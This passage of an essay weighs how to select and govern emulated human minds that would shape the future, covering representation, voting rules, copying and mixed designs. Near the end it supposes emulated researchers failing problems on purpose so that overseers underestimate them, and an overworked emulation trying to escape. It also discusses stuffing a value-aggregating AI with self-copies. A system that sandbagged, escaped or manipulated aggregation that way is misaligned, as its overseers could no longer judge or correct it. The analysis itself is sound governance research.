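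So he relies mostly on a political reason. Animals don't sponsor the project, choose to allow it or get angry about being left out, while people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. This distinction is fairly weak, because infants don't do any of those things either, and if an infant's relatives can take offence on its behalf, somebody who runs an animal sanctuary can do the same for the animals. "Everyone alive" may be the easiest line to agree on partly because animals can't take part in the negotiations.

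### Whether leaving people out matters

Supporters of the Nobel laureate proposal reply that being left out is a tiny harm compared with the joy and suffering at stake. If relying on a narrow group made a good future one percentage point more likely for 8 billion people, that would be worth as much as 80 million good lives, and few people would rather be consulted than save that many.

But the same arithmetic can also be used to argue for including people. If leaving out half the world made a bad future two percentage points more likely for that half, the expected loss would also be 80 million good lives. Large stakes make the choice more important, but they aren't evidence for either option.

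The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection in a comment on the Arbital page. He said that giving living people equal weight is only one option among many. A rich person might want weights that reflect people's current influence, someone old-fashioned might want to count everybody who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. He thought none of these was so obviously right that people would stop arguing for the others. Even a dictator who wanted to be fair could either divide the world's resources equally or leave them where they were, and people could reasonably object to both.

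He also argued that equal weights might cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. Researchers, investors and regulators can delay a project or wreck it, yet each would have only one of 8 billion equal shares. If the aim is cooperation, it might be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to obstruct the project.

This is convincing as a prediction about power, but it would be a terrible rule for choosing templates, because infants and uncontacted peoples can't obstruct anything and would get nothing. A project could try to satisfy powerful people without offering them extra templates. It could pay its investors well, let regulators inspect the computers, and promise rival governments that it won't attack them. That might not satisfy a government that wanted control for its own sake, but an extra template or two probably wouldn't either.

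Some people expect such conflicts to fade once there is enough for everyone. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant argues that most selfish wishes concern a person's own life, and that a very rich future could let different people live in different ways. Christiano accepts this for people who just want happy, ordinary lives. But many people also care about what happens elsewhere. Someone who thinks that torturing simulated minds is an atrocity will still object if other people do it on their own computers, however comfortable their own life is.

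### Whether good templates would care for everyone anyway

The same discussion includes a more ambitious claim, that "it shouldn't matter who does the job" of shaping the future. On this view, people who do the job properly won't make themselves dictators, and will reach roughly the same good outcome whoever they are. Selectors could then pick ten kind people to emulate, who would look after everyone else, and the others wouldn't need seats or vetoes.

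Even reliable care from those in power wouldn't give people everything that a say in decisions gives them, though kind people in power would certainly be better than cruel ones and would probably prevent most deliberate harm. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, argues that a say lets people govern themselves together with those they depend on, and that without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* bases the claim to a say on two essential interests, self-development and self-determination. Someone who got food, medicine and an education from emulations wouldn't be running their own life if the emulations could withdraw everything at any time.

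Giving these people a voice also corrects mistakes, since even kind people often misjudge lives unlike their own. Doctors and other outsiders, for example, often expect life with a serious disability to be worse than disabled people report. A group of emulations might conclude that deafness is a misfortune and decide to end it. Some deaf people who value their language and community would disagree and could explain why, but only if the emulations asked and had a reason to listen. The emulations might see no need to ask, since elites tend to overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

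The scan itself is a likely source of misjudgment. If it is fatal, nearly everyone who accepts it will believe that the emulation really is them or that a copy is worth dying for. Such people might see uploading as a way to save lives. If a dying woman refused to be scanned because she believed in a soul, they could decide that she was confused and scan her anyway out of compassion. Kinder templates might be more tempted to do this than indifferent ones.

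### How each plan would leave people out

Four remedies are possible. A reserved seat guarantees a group a place among the templates or on an outside body that supervises them. A proxy speaks for those who can't speak for themselves. A veto lets a group block certain decisions, and a guaranteed right prevents anyone from making certain decisions. The table lists the main groups at risk and the remedies that seem most practical for them.

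| Group | Vetted group of templates | Representative panel of templates | Most practical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychiatric diagnoses or disabilities | Health rules exclude many of them | Organisers may set no quota | Reserved seats; proxies for those who can't take part |
| Religious people who refuse scanning | They refuse, and tests count against tradition | They refuse | Seats on an outside body; a right to refuse |
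| People in poor countries | They have few contacts with the selectors | Recruitment may miss them | Reserved seats and local facilities |
| Small minorities | A small group has no room for most of them | Chance leaves many of them out | Shared seats; narrow vetoes |
| Children | They are too young to apply | They can't consent to a scan | Proxies; a second vote later |
| Future people | They don't exist yet | They don't exist yet | Proxies; limits on irreversible decisions |
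| Animals | They can't take part | They can't take part | Proxies; guaranteed rights |
| Biological humans | Every member becomes software | Every member becomes software | Vetoes and guaranteed rights |

Rights are the most controversial remedy because somebody has to write them. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy could give everyone a vote but would still need limits on what voters could decide. Yudkowsky refused to build a bill of rights into his AI. He thought he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. He also expected humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a better list. Emulated people might never produce one, so a project would have more reason than he did to set down a few rights in advance. It could let the public amend them, as long as the emulations couldn't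 do so alone.

### People excluded by the tests or the scan

Selectors could assess people with psychiatric diagnoses individually instead of banning them all, and reserve places for people who had been ill and recovered. This might reduce safety very little, since a diagnosis is a crude guide to whether someone would abuse power. People whose symptoms could make them dangerous as emulations could still sit on an outside body, where they would have one vote and couldn't copy themselves. Someone with a severe intellectual disability might be unable to consent to a scan or follow a debate. A proxy who knew them well could speak for them, but should be independent of whoever pays for their care, since the payer might prefer cheaper care to better care.

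Reserved seats among the templates fail religious people who object to scanning, for the same reason that quotas do. A better approach would be to hold a second lottery among people who refused the scan, using the invitations that organisers have to send out anyway. The winners would serve on the outside body as ordinary humans. This also avoids asking religious leaders to nominate members, which would favour older men in many faiths. The body could veto anything that made scanning compulsory, either directly or by making life impossible without it. Covering indirect compulsion is important because a right to refuse is worth little if every job goes to an emulation.

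Money solves more of the problem for poor countries. A project could reserve places in proportion to population, pay for travel, and eventually build scanning centres on every continent. Even a few regional quotas would make gaps like those in the 2021 Global Assembly less likely. But if a project paid $100,000 to the family of anyone who died in the scan, poor people might fill many of the places because they had no other way to support their children. A rule against large payments would help, though it would leave grieving families with less. Poor countries would also need some control over the computers, because a template from Malawi has little independence if a company in California can switch her off.

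Small minorities are hard to represent because there are so many of them. If a thousand peoples each made up 0.1% of humanity, a panel of 100 could seat only a tenth of them. They could share seats or take turns on an outside body, but peoples who share a seat may have little in common besides their small size.

A veto protects a minority better than a single vote does, but too many vetoes would block most proposals. If 100 minorities could each block any proposal, and each had an independent 2% chance of objecting, only about 13% of proposals would pass (0.98 to the power of 100). Each veto should therefore cover only matters such as the group's land, language or children. Uncontacted peoples can't use even a narrow veto, and visiting them to explain one could kill them by spreading disease. They would need a right to be left alone and a proxy to enforce it.

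### Children

About a third of the people alive are too young to meet Feygin and colleagues' minimum age of 21. No project should scan children if the scan would kill them, because they can't properly consent. But voting on the selection rules requires different abilities from being scanned. A twelve-year-old could understand a choice between a lottery and an appointed group at least as well as some adults, so the voting age could be much lower than the age for becoming a template.

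Younger children need proxies, and parents are the obvious candidates. But an extra vote for each child would give large families more influence, and some parents would use it to vote again for what they themselves wanted. An independent advocate would avoid that, but would know much less about any particular child. Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows why proxies can't only follow a child's own wishes. He worried that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old alone, the result might not want to become a human adult, because only the parents have that plan. He preferred to let the extrapolated majority decide what growing up should involve.

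Most children will soon be able to speak for themselves. A project could therefore make every important decision provisional and hold a new vote after 18 years, when even today's newborns would be adults. Emulations running at ten times human speed would experience this as 180 years of provisional government. They would find that tiresome, but it would be much less bad than making a decision permanent before a third of humanity has had a say.

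### Future people

Whether future people have a claim at all is disputed. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that nobody today can affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't breach the all-affected principle. One way to understand this is that a different decision today would lead different couples to meet and have different children. People living in 2300 couldn't complain that another decision would have been better for them, because under that decision they wouldn't exist.

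That reasoning is weaker for emulations because operators could save a file today and run it in 2300, so a decision made now could help or harm a particular person whose mind already exists. It also seems wrong to conclude that a group does nothing objectionable by leaving behind a miserable world, just because nobody in it would otherwise have been born.

Even if future people have claims, they can't vote. Lagerspetz thinks appointing someone to represent their interests might improve decisions, but he doesn't count this as participation because the unborn can't authorise anyone. Their representative would also be freer than other representatives, because no constituent could ever object.

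Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would be worse. They could outnumber the living by a thousand to one, so their proxy would decide everything. Whoever controlled the copying of emulations could also plan to create a trillion people who agreed with them, then claim to speak for a majority. It would be safer to give the proxy only the power to delay decisions that later generations couldn't reverse. For example, the proxy could delay a plan to delete all the saved brain scans but couldn't vote on the tax rate.

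### Animals

A vetted group might serve animals better than a representative panel would, at least if its members shared the philosophers' doubts about eating meat. But a project shouldn't rely on this, since selectors could just as easily choose people who don't care about animals.

Yudkowsky expected that a minority could protect animals under his plan, because his AI would consider how strongly people felt. A firm wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. If each emulation had one vote, the 60% would win, so proxies for animals would need some formal power, such as the right to take a case to an outside court. Guaranteed rights would also help, since a ban on causing severe pain for trivial reasons would protect animals without anyone having to work out what a chicken would want if it knew more.

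Emulation would create new animals to worry about. Researchers are likely to emulate mice long before they emulate people, and a laboratory with one working mouse emulation could run a million copies overnight. If those copies can suffer, a careless experiment could cause more pain than a conventional laboratory does in years. The project's rules for animals would have to cover emulated animals and take effect before the first human scan.

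### Biological humans living beside emulations

Even a perfectly representative panel becomes unrepresentative in one way once its members are emulated, because they no longer grow old, catch malaria or need farmland. They need electricity and computers, and might come to see a wheat field as a good site for a data centre. Their memories of having bodies should help, but might influence them less after a century of living as software.

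Equal voting wouldn't protect biological humans for long if copies could vote. A population of 1,000 emulations that doubled every month would pass 8 billion in 23 months. Biological humans would need a separate assembly whose share of power didn't depend on numbers, with a veto over decisions about land, air, food, and what anyone may do to a human body. They would also need a guaranteed income or a share of the emulations' wealth, because people who can't compete for wages could starve without anyone violating their other rights.

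The veto would have to be designed around the emulations' speed. A three-month public consultation would last two and a half years for emulations running at ten times human speed, and even patient ones would be tempted to go ahead without the result. If decisions took effect unless humans objected in time, the emulations would get their way whenever humans were slow or confused. Requiring human approval before a decision took effect would be safer. The emulations could still overwhelm the body holding the veto with thousands of clever proposals, so it would need the power to limit how many it received and technical advisers whom the emulations hadn't chosen.

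## Combining the values of many people

Giving people seats, proxies and vetoes doesn't settle what happens when they disagree. A panel that mirrored the world would presumably disagree a lot, and large surveys give some idea of which issues would divide it.

### How much values differ

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. The survey measured six traits, including patience and altruism. To measure patience, interviewers asked each person to choose between an imaginary payment now and a larger one in 12 months, then adjusted the later payment over five rounds to find the amount at which that person would switch. To measure altruism, they asked, among other things, how much of an unexpected €1,000 the person would give away.

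Falk and colleagues then calculated what share of the variation was between countries. The share would be 100% if people disagreed only with people in other countries, and zero if every country had the same average.

| Trait | Variation between countries | Variation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | 91.0% |
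| Trust in other people | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |

Two strangers from the same country differ on these traits nearly as much, on average, as two strangers from anywhere in the world. Country probably matters a bit more than the table suggests, because careless or confused answers count as differences between people from the same country.

Broader values show a similar pattern. *Whence differences in value priorities* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three sets of surveys, covering about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,000 people in 19 European countries and 85,000 people in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research on the same ten values that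 Feygin and colleagues use to describe their ideal candidate. In that research, country explained only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals.

People can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered, and the three groups often thought of different behaviour. Hanel and colleagues also describe earlier findings that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. The members of a panel could therefore all vote for equality but mean different things by it.

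Countries also differ much more on some subjects than on others. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* compares how up to 147,260 people in 88 countries answered 243 questions from the World Values Survey. On average, country explained about 31% of the variation in views on sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on science and technology.

Some of these gaps have widened. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national averages had moved apart on 27 of 40 questions. The spread between countries in views on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled, and the spread on euthanasia grew by 61%. In Australia, the share of people who thought obedience was an especially important quality in children fell from 39% to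 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. On the most divisive questions, most of the widening happened in the earlier surveys, and the gaps have since levelled off. Neighbouring countries have become more alike.

A representative panel might therefore divide along national lines over religion, sex and death, but not over how long to wait for a reward. Many of the emulations' permanent decisions would be closer to the first kind. For example, whether someone may delete a copy of themselves looks more like a question about suicide or abortion than one about saving money.

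### Whether people would agree on reflection

Surveys record what people want now. People might agree more if they knew more and thought for longer, and fast emulations could do a lot of thinking.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some disagreement would always remain because good things conflict. More liberty can mean less equality, mercy can conflict with justice, and there is no common scale for weighing them. Someone who chooses one loses something of real value, and another person can choose differently without making a mistake. This view, called value pluralism, applies to a single person as well as to a group, so even one admirable template would have to sacrifice some good things for others.

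John Rawls thought reasonable people in a free society would go on disagreeing about religion and the good life because the evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague, and people's different experiences affect how they judge both. He hoped they could still agree on fair political rules, each for their own reasons.

Yudkowsky's extrapolated-volition proposal relies on people's values converging at least partly. Arbital gives the example of someone who campaigns to ban green shoes and sincerely believes their motive is goodness. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they might find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and drop the campaign. If many moral disagreements are like this, better self-knowledge would resolve them.

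*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a post on LessWrong, argues that extrapolation could drive people apart as easily as bring them together. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, because ordinary life limits what each of them can do. Their ideologies matter more when they vote, and most when they imagine redesigning the universe. According to the post, each one's ideal universe would probably be hell for the others. One reply was that extrapolation should work out how people would act in concrete situations they were living through, and mostly leave out their grand plans. That might help an AI that can model such situations, but it helps emulations less, because their job might be to redesign the world.

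The evidence is mixed on whether reflection leads people to agree. The deliberative poll in Dallas brought Republicans and Democrats closer together on most of the policies that had divided them. But professional philosophers have had decades to think and are still split over whether a person would survive a teletransporter, which bears directly on whether copying someone is a good idea. Reflection probably removes disagreements that come from factual mistakes, but it seems to leave plenty of others.

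### Why a group needs a rule

Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. It would protect people from an AI that planned to turn them into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it would let them choose their own pizza toppings. Emulations in charge of the world couldn't leave every disputed matter alone. For example, if they failed to agree on a limit on copying, people would copy themselves without limit, which some of the emulations wanted.

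The members can't simply ask what the group wants, because there may be no answer. Suppose 100 emulations have some spare computing power and three possible uses for it.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Medicine | Space travel | New emulations |
| 33 | Space travel | New emulations | Medicine |
| 33 | New emulations | Medicine | Space travel |

Medicine beats space travel by 67 votes to 33, and space travel beats new emulations by 67 to 33. But new emulations beat medicine by 66 to 34. Whichever option the group picks, about two-thirds of the members would have preferred one particular alternative. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered this problem.

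A chair who holds two votes in a row can therefore decide the result by choosing their order. If medicine and space travel compete first, medicine wins and then loses to new emulations. If space travel and new emulations compete first, space travel wins and then loses to medicine. Arbital describes a person with circular preferences about pizza and suggests letting them choose from all the toppings at once. If this group voted on all the options at once, medicine would win with 34 votes, even though 66 members preferred new emulations to medicine.

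A diverse panel has no single will until a rule combines its members' values. Different rules that all seem fair can produce different results for the same members.

### One dispute under five rules

Suppose 100 emulations, each from a different template, have to decide how much copying to allow. Fifty-five want no limit. Thirty-five want a cap of ten copies per template. The other ten think that copying a person is a grave wrong and want a ban. The table gives each side's satisfaction with each outcome, from 0 to 10. (The numbers are invented.)

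| Members | No limit | Cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 who want no limit | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 35 who want a cap | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 who want a ban | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Here is what would happen if everyone voted honestly.

| Rule | Outcome | Who does best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No limit | The 55 |
| Two-thirds vote, with a veto for any ten members | Whatever the existing rule is | Whoever likes the existing rule |
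| Parliament in which members spend votes | Cap | The 35 |
| Bargaining, with a random dictator if talks fail | Cap | The 35 |
| Separate territories | All three, in different places | Everyone at first, then probably the 55 |

A majority vote counts the people who want something without measuring how much they want it. The 55 people in the majority would be nearly as happy with a cap, but under this rule they have no reason to accept one.

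The two-thirds rule favours the existing arrangement. If copying is banned, the cap has 90 supporters but the ten can veto it. If copying is unlimited, the cap has only 45 supporters. A new group of emulations would probably start without any rule on copying, so the two-thirds rule, though designed to protect minorities, would give this minority the outcome it hates most.

Members of a parliament like the one Arbital describes have limited influence, which they can concentrate on the questions they care about most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested this model for a person torn between several moral theories, with delegates arguing for each theory. Suppose each of the 100 members has ten votes to spread over ten decisions. The 55 might spend one vote each on the choice between a cap and no limit, because they have little to lose. If the other 45 spend two each, the cap wins by 90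 votes to 55, and the 55 have more votes left for other decisions. The ten could put all 100 of their votes behind a ban, but the other 90 members could defeat it by spending two each.

Yudkowsky relies on this mechanism to let a committed minority protect animals. It works better for an AI that can read how strongly people feel than for emulations who have to tell each other, because an emulation could pretend to care about copying to get something in return for giving way.

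The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the members fail to agree, and the choice of this fallback can matter more than anything they say in the negotiations. Suppose the fallback is to draw one member at random, who then decides alone. For the 55 who favor unlimited copying, this lottery is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.10 × 0, or 8.65, while a guaranteed cap is worth 9. The other two groups also prefer the cap to the lottery, so all 100 members would accept it. But if the fallback were unlimited copying, the 55 would refuse the cap, and if it were a ban, the ten who favor a ban would refuse it.

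Giving each side a separate territory, with its own computers and rules, wouldn't satisfy the ten, because they object to copying wherever it happens. The territories wouldn't stay equal either, because the one with unlimited copying could soon have nearly all the people. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, similarly worry that the first society to reach unclaimed resources in space could quickly dwarf the others and leave them powerless. When a commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposed separate communities, another replied that the separation would be permanent, even if people later learned something that would make them flee from it in horror.

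Dividing resources works best when the two sides want different things. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways to split resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more well-being from each unit: all to humans, all to the digital minds, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would find the third option about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology could create so much wealth. No such bargain could satisfy the ten, because they don't want a share of anything.

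Members can easily see which rule would help them in the copying dispute, so they would probably argue about the rule instead. Arbital points out that two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it, especially before they have the answer. A project should similarly have its panel agree on a rule before anyone is scanned, when members can't yet tell which disputes will come up or which side they'll be on.

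### When a few members want to do harm

The random-dictator fallback worked well in the copying dispute because nobody wanted to hurt anyone. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page about what happens when somebody does want to hurt others. He credited Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, with identifying the problem. Cederborg had noticed that Bostrom's original parliament used this fallback.

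Suppose 99 of the 100 members agree on the best possible future, which is worth 1 to each of them. A future in which they get nothing is worth 0. The last member sincerely wants to put everyone else in Hell, which is worth −100. If talks fail, each of the 99 can expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99 would do better to let the one member use every resource in the universe as he liked, as long as he promised not to put them in Hell. He needs no allies and doesn't have to bluff. If Hell were only 50 times as bad as the best future is good, the fallback would be worth 0.49 to the others, and he could still demand about half of everything.

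Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal. That is a large concession, since he had used Bostrom's parliament on the same page to reassure people in the minority. It also suggests that even very clever templates may miss flaws in the rules they adopt.

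The problem could easily arise in practice, because a large unvetted panel would probably include somebody dangerous. Not all dangerous people want to create Hell, but one who does is enough to cause the problem. Giving in to him would also encourage others to pretend to be like him, or even to have their minds edited to become like him. Bostrom and Shulman note that extortion can make everyone worse off, and that advanced AI might discourage it by making commitments credible. The 99 could then commit in advance to never giving in.

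A simple majority vote avoids this problem because the sadist loses 99 to 1. Changing what people get if talks fail can make bargaining safer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. If everyone were guaranteed that much even when talks failed, the sadist would have little to offer in exchange for concessions. He could still block an agreement that had to be unanimous, so the rules shouldn't require unanimity.

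### When most people are selfish

A majority vote can't prevent cruelty if most of the voters are cruel. Yudkowsky calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. He imagines that 90% of humanity, even after full extrapolation, would happily allow people to own artificial minds as slaves, as long as they were among the owners. They would enjoy it so much that the objections of the other 10% wouldn't be enough to stop it, even in a parliament.

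The surveys make this look unlikely, since people in more than 50 countries rank benevolence and universalism among their most important values. But people have often applied such values only to those they considered fully human, and many might not see software that way.

Yudkowsky's answer is a check in several stages. It's meant for an AI that can extrapolate people's volitions.

1. The AI works out everyone's extrapolated volition, ignoring any worry people have about the check that follows.
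2. It then works out the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much each contributed. They can only approve or reject the first result. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The contributors approve or reject this version.
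4. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Contributors get only a yes-or-no vote because anyone who could edit the result would be tempted to take over the future. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at its plans and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they could edit the plans, they would put the deaths back. Contributors are supposed to judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow, so the AI also removes any thought that they might prefer the fallback.

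Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the third stage. Someone who thinks it's fine for the powerful to disregard others can't consistently complain when the people running the project disregard him.

This is a clever reply to Yudkowsky's example, but it gives investors and programmers a veto that nobody else has. If those contributors are the selfish ones, they could reject a decent result. They can only answer yes or no, so they can't choose what happens instead, but they could still start again with a different design.

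The check is also much harder to run with emulated people. Human contributors can't forget that a fallback exists when they vote, though a project could ask saved copies of emulations who had never heard of one. No one knows how to remove only the selfish parts of an emulation, so the project would have to remove whole people, who by then would hold power and might refuse to go. Screening people before the scan would be easier. An outside yes-or-no vote on the emulations' plans would be more practical, because it doesn't require editing anyone's mind.

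### When voters can copy themselves

The votes so far have all had exactly 100 voters. If every emulation has a vote, any member can make enough copies of themselves to outvote the other 99. If the others copy themselves too, whoever can afford the most computers will win the votes.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a version of this in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a 2010 post on LessWrong. A villain has lost the race to build a powerful AI, and his rivals are about to switch on one that will follow humanity's combined wishes. He first uses brain-scanning technology to make a huge number of copies of himself, so the wishes that the AI combines are mostly his. This works as long as the copies count as people, even if they do nothing useful.

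Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They tentatively suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. This is awkward because they also propose that how a mind came to exist shouldn't affect its moral status. They reply that minds with equal moral status don't always need equal treatment. That may be right, but each copy would still lose political power because of a crime somebody else committed.

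The simplest alternative is to give each template one vote and divide it among the copies, so a thousand copies would have a thousandth of a vote each. Nobody could gain votes by copying. But after a few decades of separate experience, two copies might disagree about almost everything. Each would still have only a thousandth of a vote, while a newborn human would get a full vote as an adult.

A commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggested counting copies by how much they differ. A perfect copy would add nothing at first and would gain weight only as its experiences diverged from the original's. This is fairer, but someone who owned many copies could still exploit it. If a thousand copies shared 95% of their experiences and the other 5% were unique to each, together they would count as about 51 people. The owner could easily raise that number by giving each copy a different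 hobby. The commenter accepted that mass replication would remain a problem if the copies were really diverse, and proposed a separate limit on what any group could gain from population growth.

Limiting copying would deal with the cause, but members would have to agree on the limit early. If the 55 in the copying dispute win unlimited copying and every emulation gets a vote, the other 45 may never again have a chance of winning a vote. Dividing votes by template would prevent this, but a large family of copies could still earn more than everyone else, buy most of the hardware, and pay for things it couldn't win in a vote.

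### Whether a like-minded group avoids the problem

Ten people with nearly identical values would need much less of this. They would reach the same decision under any of the five rules, and careful vetting would make it less likely that one of them was a sadist. This is an advantage for a team with only technical work to do.

But selectors can't easily tell whether ten people have the same values. The shared house that Feygin and colleagues propose would show whether the finalists were kind, patient and easy to live with. If people with completely different ideologies can behave alike in daily life, though, as the LessWrong post argues, a year of observation would reveal little about what each would do with a galaxy. The finalists might all say they believe in equality but disagree about whether a copy is equal to its original. Choosing everyone from one country wouldn't help much either,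 because most of the variation in traits like patience and altruism is within countries.

Even if the ten really agree, other people still disagree with one another. Suppose the world is divided in the same way as the 100 members, and the selectors happen to choose ten people who all want no limit on copying. The ten vote for it unanimously and see no conflict to resolve. The 45% of humanity who wanted something else lose, as they would have under a majority vote, but this time nobody has counted their preferences, so to them the group is a dictator that the selectors picked.

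A like-minded group is also less likely than a diverse panel to start with a rule for settling disagreements, because the need for one is less obvious. After a few decades of subjective time, ten friends without such a rule could find themselves divided over something none of them had thought about before the scan. Agreeing on a rule would be harder by then, because each of them would know which one favoured their own side.

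A project could look for hidden disagreements before it scanned anyone. It could give each finalist the same detailed list of disputes, such as how many copies to allow and whether to stop a distant community from torturing its own emulations, and have them answer separately and in private. If their answers differed, the group would still need a rule for combining them. If all ten agreed, the project could put the same questions to a random sample of the public to estimate how many people the ten would overrule.

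## Mixed designs and widening the group later

A project that checked its finalists' answers against a random sample of the public would already mix the two proposals. It could go further by letting living people choose the templates, leaving permanent decisions to humans, or starting with a small group and promising to add more people later. Nobody has tried any of this with emulations, so the evidence again comes from arithmetic and comparable human institutions.

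### A lottery panel that picks the templates

Organisers would draw a panel of perhaps 200 living people by lottery, with the usual quotas. The panel would spend several months studying emulation and hearing from people who disagree about it. It would then write the selection criteria and instructions for the emulations, such as a limit on copying. Professional testers would apply the criteria to volunteers and send the panel a list of names, from which it would choose ten.

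Panel members don't have to be scanned, so people who believe in souls or have young children can take part fully, while the templates can still be people with rare skills. Having ordinary people write the criteria also makes it harder for a project's staff to define wisdom as their own traits.

The panel's power depends on the length of the list. If the testers cut 5,000 volunteers to 12 names, the panel can reject only two of them, so the testers have made nearly all of the choice. With 200 names the panel has real power, but it has to judge the character of 200 strangers. A list of about 40, which the panel could reject as a whole, might be a reasonable compromise.

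Venice used a similar mixture from 1268 until 1797 to choose its doge, a head of state who normally served for life. The Great Council drew lots to pick 30 of its members, and a second draw cut them to nine. The nine elected 40 men, another draw cut those to 12, and elections and draws kept alternating until a final group of 41 elected the doge. The draws made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the elections could keep out obviously unsuitable men. Each doge also swore to obey a written list of restrictions, which officials revised between reigns. In later centuries, inspectors examined each doge's conduct after his death and could fine his heirs.

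Venice's system lasted for five centuries, though only nobles took part. The restrictions worked largely because the powerful families around the doge could enforce them. Unlike a doge, an emulation might never die. Its instructions would be a document it had read, not part of its program, so it would follow them only if it wanted to or if somebody could make it. The instructions would also go out of date, because the panel couldn't foresee most of the questions that would arise. Drawing a new panel each year to revise them would help, as long as the emulations still had to follow them.

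### A light screen and a lottery

Organisers could instead exclude only volunteers with strong evidence against them, such as a conviction for torture or a record of trying to seize power by force, and draw the whole group by lot from the rest. They would have little room to favour their friends, because they could reject someone only for a reason on a published list. The group would also keep roughly the same mix of outlooks as the volunteers.

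The weakness of this design is safety. On the earlier screening figures, a group of 200 would more likely than not include somebody dangerous even after a fairly good test, and a light screen would presumably catch fewer dangerous people. So the design makes sense only if members can't copy themselves or act without the others' agreement.

Drawing names before testing would let a project vet each person more thoroughly. Suppose it has 10,000 volunteers and $10 million for tests. Testing everyone would leave $1,000 per person, which might pay for a day of interviews. If the project first drew 400 people and tested only them, it could spend $25,000 on each and interview their former colleagues, neighbours and ex-spouses. A second draw among those who passed, using the same quotas, would then fill the 200 places. But investigators with that much information can find a reason to reject almost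 anybody, so an independent body should hear appeals. Neither order addresses the problem of people refusing a fatal scan.

### Experts for technical work only

A project could emulate a few AI safety researchers and leave every decision about goals to biological people. An outside assembly would set the research questions. The emulations would work on isolated computers, human reviewers would check the results, and the assembly would decide what to build. This design uses experts for work that other people can check, and people who refuse to be scanned lose none of their power.

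Checking the emulations' research looks manageable on a small scale. A hundred emulations running at ten times human speed do 1,000 person-years of research in a calendar year. If checking a result takes 5% as long as producing it, 50 full-time reviewers could keep up. But 10,000 emulations would need 5,000 reviewers, and there may not be that many qualified people. Mathematical proofs are easier, since a computer program can check them. Even then, the emulations could fail at certain problems on purpose so that everyone underestimated them.

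Separating technical questions from questions about ends is harder. Suppose the assembly asks for a safe AI. The researchers then have to decide whether an AI that never hurts anyone but gradually takes over every job counts as safe. If they think of a hundred designs and present three, the assembly can't choose any of the other 97. A second team of emulations could look for what the first left out, though two teams from the same small field might well leave out the same things.

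The researchers would also have interests. Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working because it no longer saw the point of the project. The person who proposed emulation without a scan was confident that an emulation would normally wish its original well, but thought that one forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape. Pay, time off and a fixed end date would make the arrangement fairer and probably safer. But when the end date came, the emulations would be experienced, very capable people with no say in how the world was run, and it would be hard to justify continuing to exclude them.

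### A few now and many later

Staged widening means emulating perhaps ten people, watching them for a few years, and then scanning larger and larger batches until everyone who wants a place has one. Mistakes in the early scans would harm fewer people. Scanning might also become cheaper, and it might stop being fatal, which would make later batches less biased towards people willing to die for a place.

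The plan depends on powerful people choosing to share their power. When Wei Dai raised this in the 2025 discussion, the proposer replied only that they would fight for a place themselves and, if they got one, would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists next rather than become sole ruler. The proposer may well be sincere, but the reply gives no reason to expect others to do the same.

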